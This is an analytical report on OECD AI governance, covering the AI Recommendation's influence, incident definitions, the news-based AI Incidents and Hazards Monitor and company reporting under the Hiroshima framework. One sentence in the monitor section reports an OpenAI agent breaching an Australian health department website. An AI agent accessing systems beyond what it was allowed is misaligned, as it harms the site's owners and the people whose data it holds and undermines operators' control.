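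### Has the Recommendation influenced governments?

The G20 was the quickest to take up the Recommendation. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted it, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed a set of AI Principles drawn from it. Governments that had not signed the Recommendation, including China and India, therefore also approved the OECD's ideas, though welcoming principles at a summit is a weaker commitment than adhering to them.

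A government may cite the Recommendation, copy its wording, or behave differently because of it, and these are separate kinds of influence on national policy.

Governments often cite the principles. Japan referred to them when drafting its AI guidelines for business, Korea included them in its national strategy and ethical standards, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidance for their public sectors. These examples come from what adherents told the OECD, and governments have a strong incentive to mention a text they have signed when answering a questionnaire about it. The examples still show that officials knew the principles and found them worth quoting.

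The best example of copied wording is the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, whose central passage matches the OECD's. This matters more than a citation because the definition helps determine which products the law covers. But the shared wording does not show that the OECD influenced the duties the Act imposes.

It is much harder to document that the Recommendation has changed what governments do. The Netherlands now requires its public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights when they use algorithms. The OECD lists this requirement under the principle on human rights and fairness, and it must have changed what some Dutch officials do. But the OECD offers no evidence that the Dutch government introduced it because of the Recommendation. Convincing evidence would be something like a ministry's record of changing its plans after consulting the text, but the OECD's 2024 report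 relies on examples that merely fit the principles.

### Are governments relabelling what they already do?

Critics can reasonably suspect that governments list existing or planned policies under the OECD's headings and call this implementation. The OECD's own 2024 report cites a 2016 French law on algorithms used by government as an example for the transparency principle, although the Recommendation was not adopted until 2019. Aaronson found even older programmes in the database, including a Belgian research centre that began work in 1984. Italy listed a supercomputing centre whose parent consortium dates from 1969. She concluded that policymakers had "revamped" many existing structures and programmes to address AI.

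Some relabelling is harmless. An old research centre can start useful work on AI, and a law that already protects people need not be passed again. But the OECD is wrong to count such entries as evidence of the Recommendation's effect. The growth in national strategies is also hard to attribute to the Recommendation, since governments had many other reasons to write them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developing countries new to AI policy accounted for more than half of newly adopted strategies. Most developing countries have never signed the Recommendation, so adherence can hardly explain that trend.

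The OECD argues that the Recommendation is useful even without enforcement, because shared terms make it easier for governments to compare policies and write compatible rules. Most adherents that answered the questionnaire reported benefits of this sort. The argument is strongest for definitions, because a company can more easily work out which countries' rules apply to it if their regulators mean roughly the same thing by "AI system".

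Using the same terms does not lead governments to adopt the same rules, though. A legal guide on JD Supra's *AI Watch* expresses doubt that the OECD's urging will be enough to stop national approaches from drifting apart. The usefulness of comparisons also depends on how good the information governments report is. The database's list of programmes helps officials find ideas, but it has lacked the evaluations they need to know which ones to copy. On the available evidence, the Recommendation has clearly influenced how governments describe AI policy, but its effect on what they do is unproven.

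### How other international bodies compare

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics reaches far more countries than the OECD's, since nearly every state belongs to UNESCO. It is also non-binding, but UNESCO follows up with readiness assessments of individual countries, such as the one it published for Saudi Arabia in December 2024. The Council of Europe's AI convention has the most legal force, because it binds the countries that ratify it and requires them to report on how they apply it. CAIDP counted 41 countries that endorsed it in 2024, though endorsing the convention does not make a country a party to it. The UN has almost the same membership as UNESCO, and its 2024 Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, is non-binding. Follow-up on the compact relies on scientific advice and discussion among governments. The OECD has fewer members than UNESCO or the UN and less legal force than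 the convention, but it runs regular surveys and has a permanent staff to compare the answers.

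## What does the OECD know about AI risks and what companies do about them?

The OECD relies mainly on news reports to learn about AI harms, and on companies' own accounts to learn what they do to prevent those harms. Both sources have weaknesses because journalists cover what interests their readers and companies decide what to disclose.

### What counts as an AI incident?

OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which the Committee approved on 14 March 2024, separates harm that has happened from harm that might. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

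- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. When hospital software recommends a dangerous dose, the event is a hazard if a nurse notices in time and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. The paper also proposes terms for the worst cases, such as "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster".

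In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a standard form to help countries record such events in the same way. They collected 88 possible criteria from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recall portal, its incident monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database, whose entries people review by hand. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 others.

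Only seven of the form's 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity of the harm and its type. A valid report can therefore leave out the name of the system, its developer, the country and the date. This makes it easier for a witness who knows little to file a report, but a regulator would need those details to find out whether one product keeps failing. Countries can make more fields mandatory, and they don't have to use the form.

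### How the monitor sorts the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public website that applies these definitions to news coverage. Language models do most of the work, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI.
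2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of the three articles about an "incident" describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
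5. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to form a separate event, so a long-running story may count more than once. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

The entries vary widely in seriousness. On 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AIM* listed a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid in Britain, and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website that June. It also classed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components as a hazard. Another entry recorded 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and its AI-generated explanation described them as a violation of labour rights. That looks wrong, because redundancies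 don't normally break labour law, although a broad reading of "harm to communities" might still cover the job cuts.

### Has harm from AI more than tripled?

OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that media-reported AI incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). Harm may not have grown in proportion to the number of reports.

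Growing coverage of AI probably explains much of the rise. According to the monitor's front page, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a January 2026 talk about the monitor, described the share as stable. Either way, AI news overall must have grown about as fast as news of AI harm, or faster.

Greater use of AI is another explanation, and in this case the additional harm is real. If one in every million chatbot conversations ends badly, three times as many conversations will produce three times as many bad endings, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous. A health ministry needs to know the total, but a regulator judging whether products are getting safer needs the rate. The monitor can't provide the rate because it doesn't measure how much people use each system.

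The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling earlier events in the same way, which should make the years comparable once it finishes.

The AI Incident Database counts far fewer incidents than the OECD's monitor. It recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, whereas the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The totals depend on how each project collects and defines events, but both rose. TIME reported steady growth in deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions in the AI Incident Database, while attributing part of the database's overall rise to media attention. Total harm has very probably increased, but the OECD's figures are a poor measure of how much.

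By 1 December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, roughly 600 more than three weeks earlier. That is about 28 a day, compared with 11 a day in 2025, although relabelled older events may account for some of the difference.

The monitor is better suited to tracking what the public debate is about. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gained attention, some came and went, and others declined. But a theme may decline because journalists have lost interest in it, rather than because companies have made their systems safer.

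For risks further in the future, the OECD relied on expert judgement. Its November 2024 paper on AI's future benefits, risks and policy imperatives drew on the work of an expert group on AI futures. The paper's ten priority risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentration of power, failures in critical systems, and greater inequality. Some of these would be hard to detect by monitoring the news, since power can become concentrated without any single event for a newspaper to report.

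### From the G7's code to an OECD questionnaire

The G7 agreed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in October 2023. Its eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI include identifying risks, looking for vulnerabilities after release, sharing information, securing systems, marking AI-generated content and researching safety. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations that signed up to the code were applying it.

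A G7 working group oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, known as the Hiroshima reporting framework, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, academics and civil society. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by Italy's G7 presidency. The testers included developers of advanced AI, start-ups and auditing firms. The OECD opened the questionnaire to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025.

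Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) presented it as simpler, particularly for small companies. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can now focus on the questions relevant to them. The new version also includes links to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

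The Committee has much less control over this project than over the incident definitions:

| Work | Who is in charge |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions of incidents and hazards | The Committee approved them |
| Common form for reporting incidents | GPAI approved it, after the Committee's AI working party had discussed it |
| Incident monitor | An expert group started it, and the OECD runs it |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | The G7 |
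| Hiroshima reporting framework | The G7 requested it and oversaw the first draft; the Secretariat runs it and analyses the reports |
| Due diligence guidance for AI | The Committee and the OECD's Investment Committee |

GPAI also helps set the direction of the reporting framework. According to the OECD summary, the priorities GPAI ministers chose in February 2026 included making the questionnaire more accessible. The G7 and OECD accounts of the framework's origins do not mention a decision by the Committee.

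### What organisations have to answer

The first version had 39 questions, most of which asked for written explanations rather than a yes or no. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the first round, sets out the seven themes the questions covered, which version 2.0 keeps.

| Theme | What organisations describe |
| --- | --- |
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they test systems and assess what could go wrong |
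| Risk management and information security | How they handle security weaknesses and privacy incidents |
| Transparency reporting | What they publish about a system's abilities and limits |
| Organisational governance and incident management | Their internal policies and how they tell the public about risks |
| Content authentication and provenance | How people can tell that they are dealing with AI-generated content |
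| Research and investment | Their work on AI safety and on reducing harm to society |
| Human and global interests | How they spread AI's benefits and help users understand it |

Organisations' answers about how they identify risks from agents differed a good deal. One company with fewer than ten employees wrote that it checks which tools and connections each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action". Other organisations described reviews of the system's architecture and formal threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attack or failure could spread through the whole system. The small company's check is simpler but addresses the same problem, because an agent that can make payments is much more dangerous than one that runs on the same model but can only read a calendar.

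### Who has filed

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. According to the OECD list, they filed another 31 between June and September 2026, and four more appeared that November. Most of the best-known Western developers have taken part at least once.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Filed | Filed |
| Microsoft | Filed | Filed |
| OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
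| Google | Filed | Probably filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged, not yet filed |
| Cohere | Not filed | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Not filed | Pledged, not yet filed |
| Meta | Not filed | Not filed |
| SpaceXAI, which develops Grok | Not filed | Not filed |

(The OECD's list has a nameless American entry in each year. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* names Google among the 2025 filers, so the 2026 entry is probably Google's too.)

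The first version's rules required filers to be based in an OECD or GPAI country or in one that adheres to the AI Recommendation, which excluded companies based in China. Many filers are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, which has filed twice.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it came out. Of the 55 whose names are legible on the OECD's list, 20 had filed reports by the end of November. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September, but its next full analysis will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi filed reports but are not on the list. For 16 of the 25 reports from 2025, the same organisation has since filed another, if the unnamed entry is Google's.

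The mix of countries also changed. No French organisations filed in 2025, but nine of the 31 that filed in the summer of 2026 were French. France held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch, so domestic recruitment probably explains much of the increase.

### What the reports contain

Bogen and her colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, and nine of the 24 came from Japanese organisations. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users, and several marked questions as "not applicable".

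Such differences make it hard to compare two companies' precautions. If one company describes its general policy on testing and another describes the tests it ran on a single model, a reader can't tell which company tests more thoroughly. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the findings of the organisation's first analysis, which covered 20 organisations, as "preliminary insights".

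Version 2.0 deals with part of this problem by combining tick-box answers with written descriptions, so analysts can count how many organisations report a practice. OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post by Secretariat staff, introduced the 31 new reports, and a second post, OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, counted the answers on agents:

| Organisations | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Filed between June and September 2026 | 31 |
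| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 |
| Report specific ways to identify risks from agents | 20 of the 26 |
| Explain how they cover agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 of the 26 |
| Assess the whole system, including tools, data and connections | 8 of the 26 |

The last figure is the most worrying. An agent's model may pass every safety test and still cause damage because someone has connected it to the wrong database, and 18 of the 26 organisations did not describe an assessment that would catch this. Some of them may do one without having reported it, so eight is the minimum number that do. But the organisations volunteered, and companies that pay less attention to risk are probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the proportion that do such an assessment could well be lower among all companies that use agents.

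### Can anyone rely on what companies write about themselves?

The OECD publishes the reports in full without reviewing or verifying them, and nobody else audits them. It states in a disclaimer that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the Code of Conduct. A company can describe its best practices and leave out its failures, or decline to file, without penalty. CAIDP, which supports the Hiroshima process, told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection, and asked for enforceable rules.

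Supporters of the framework reply that a public statement is easier to challenge than a private one. A customer can ask a supplier why its report doesn't mention a test that a competitor describes, and a former employee can point out that a claim is false. Bogen and her colleagues found that preparing a report can also push organisations with less developed procedures to improve them, and that it gives more experienced ones a reason to co-ordinate their teams. But they judged that public reporting alone was unlikely to ensure good risk management, and they recommended stronger verification.

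The framework could also save companies from answering similar questions for every government. Paula Goldman, a Salesforce executive, argued in a 2026 post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, that fragmented national rules are the main obstacle to responsible AI adoption. Salesforce sells AI agents in many countries, so it has an interest in a single voluntary standard, but duplicate paperwork is a real burden, especially for small companies. So far the saving is limited, because a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

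On balance, the critics are right that the reports are weak evidence of what a company's engineers do, though they are good evidence of what the company is willing to say in public. Scrutiny by customers and journalists works only if they read the reports and can check them, and nobody has the job of doing so. Companies have also resisted more demanding comparisons. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations about the first round, the researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

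On 29 May 2026, the day after the launch of version 2.0, G7 ministers praised the revised framework in their declaration, G7 (2026), and acknowledged international efforts to bring in more organisations. They also announced talks on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare, involving the OECD and an international network of specialists in measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They did not make reporting compulsory or provide for audits.

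### Advice on what companies should do

The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI, published on 19 February 2026, advises companies on responsible business conduct, whereas a Hiroshima report describes what an organisation already does. Cormann presented the guidance as a way for companies to find their way through the growing number of laws and voluntary frameworks.

A bank buying software to screen job applicants could use the guidance to decide what to ask the supplier about discrimination, and what to do if the answers are inadequate. It could then describe that process in a Hiroshima report. But the guidance doesn't require the bank to publish anything, so outsiders may find it even harder to tell whether a company has followed it.
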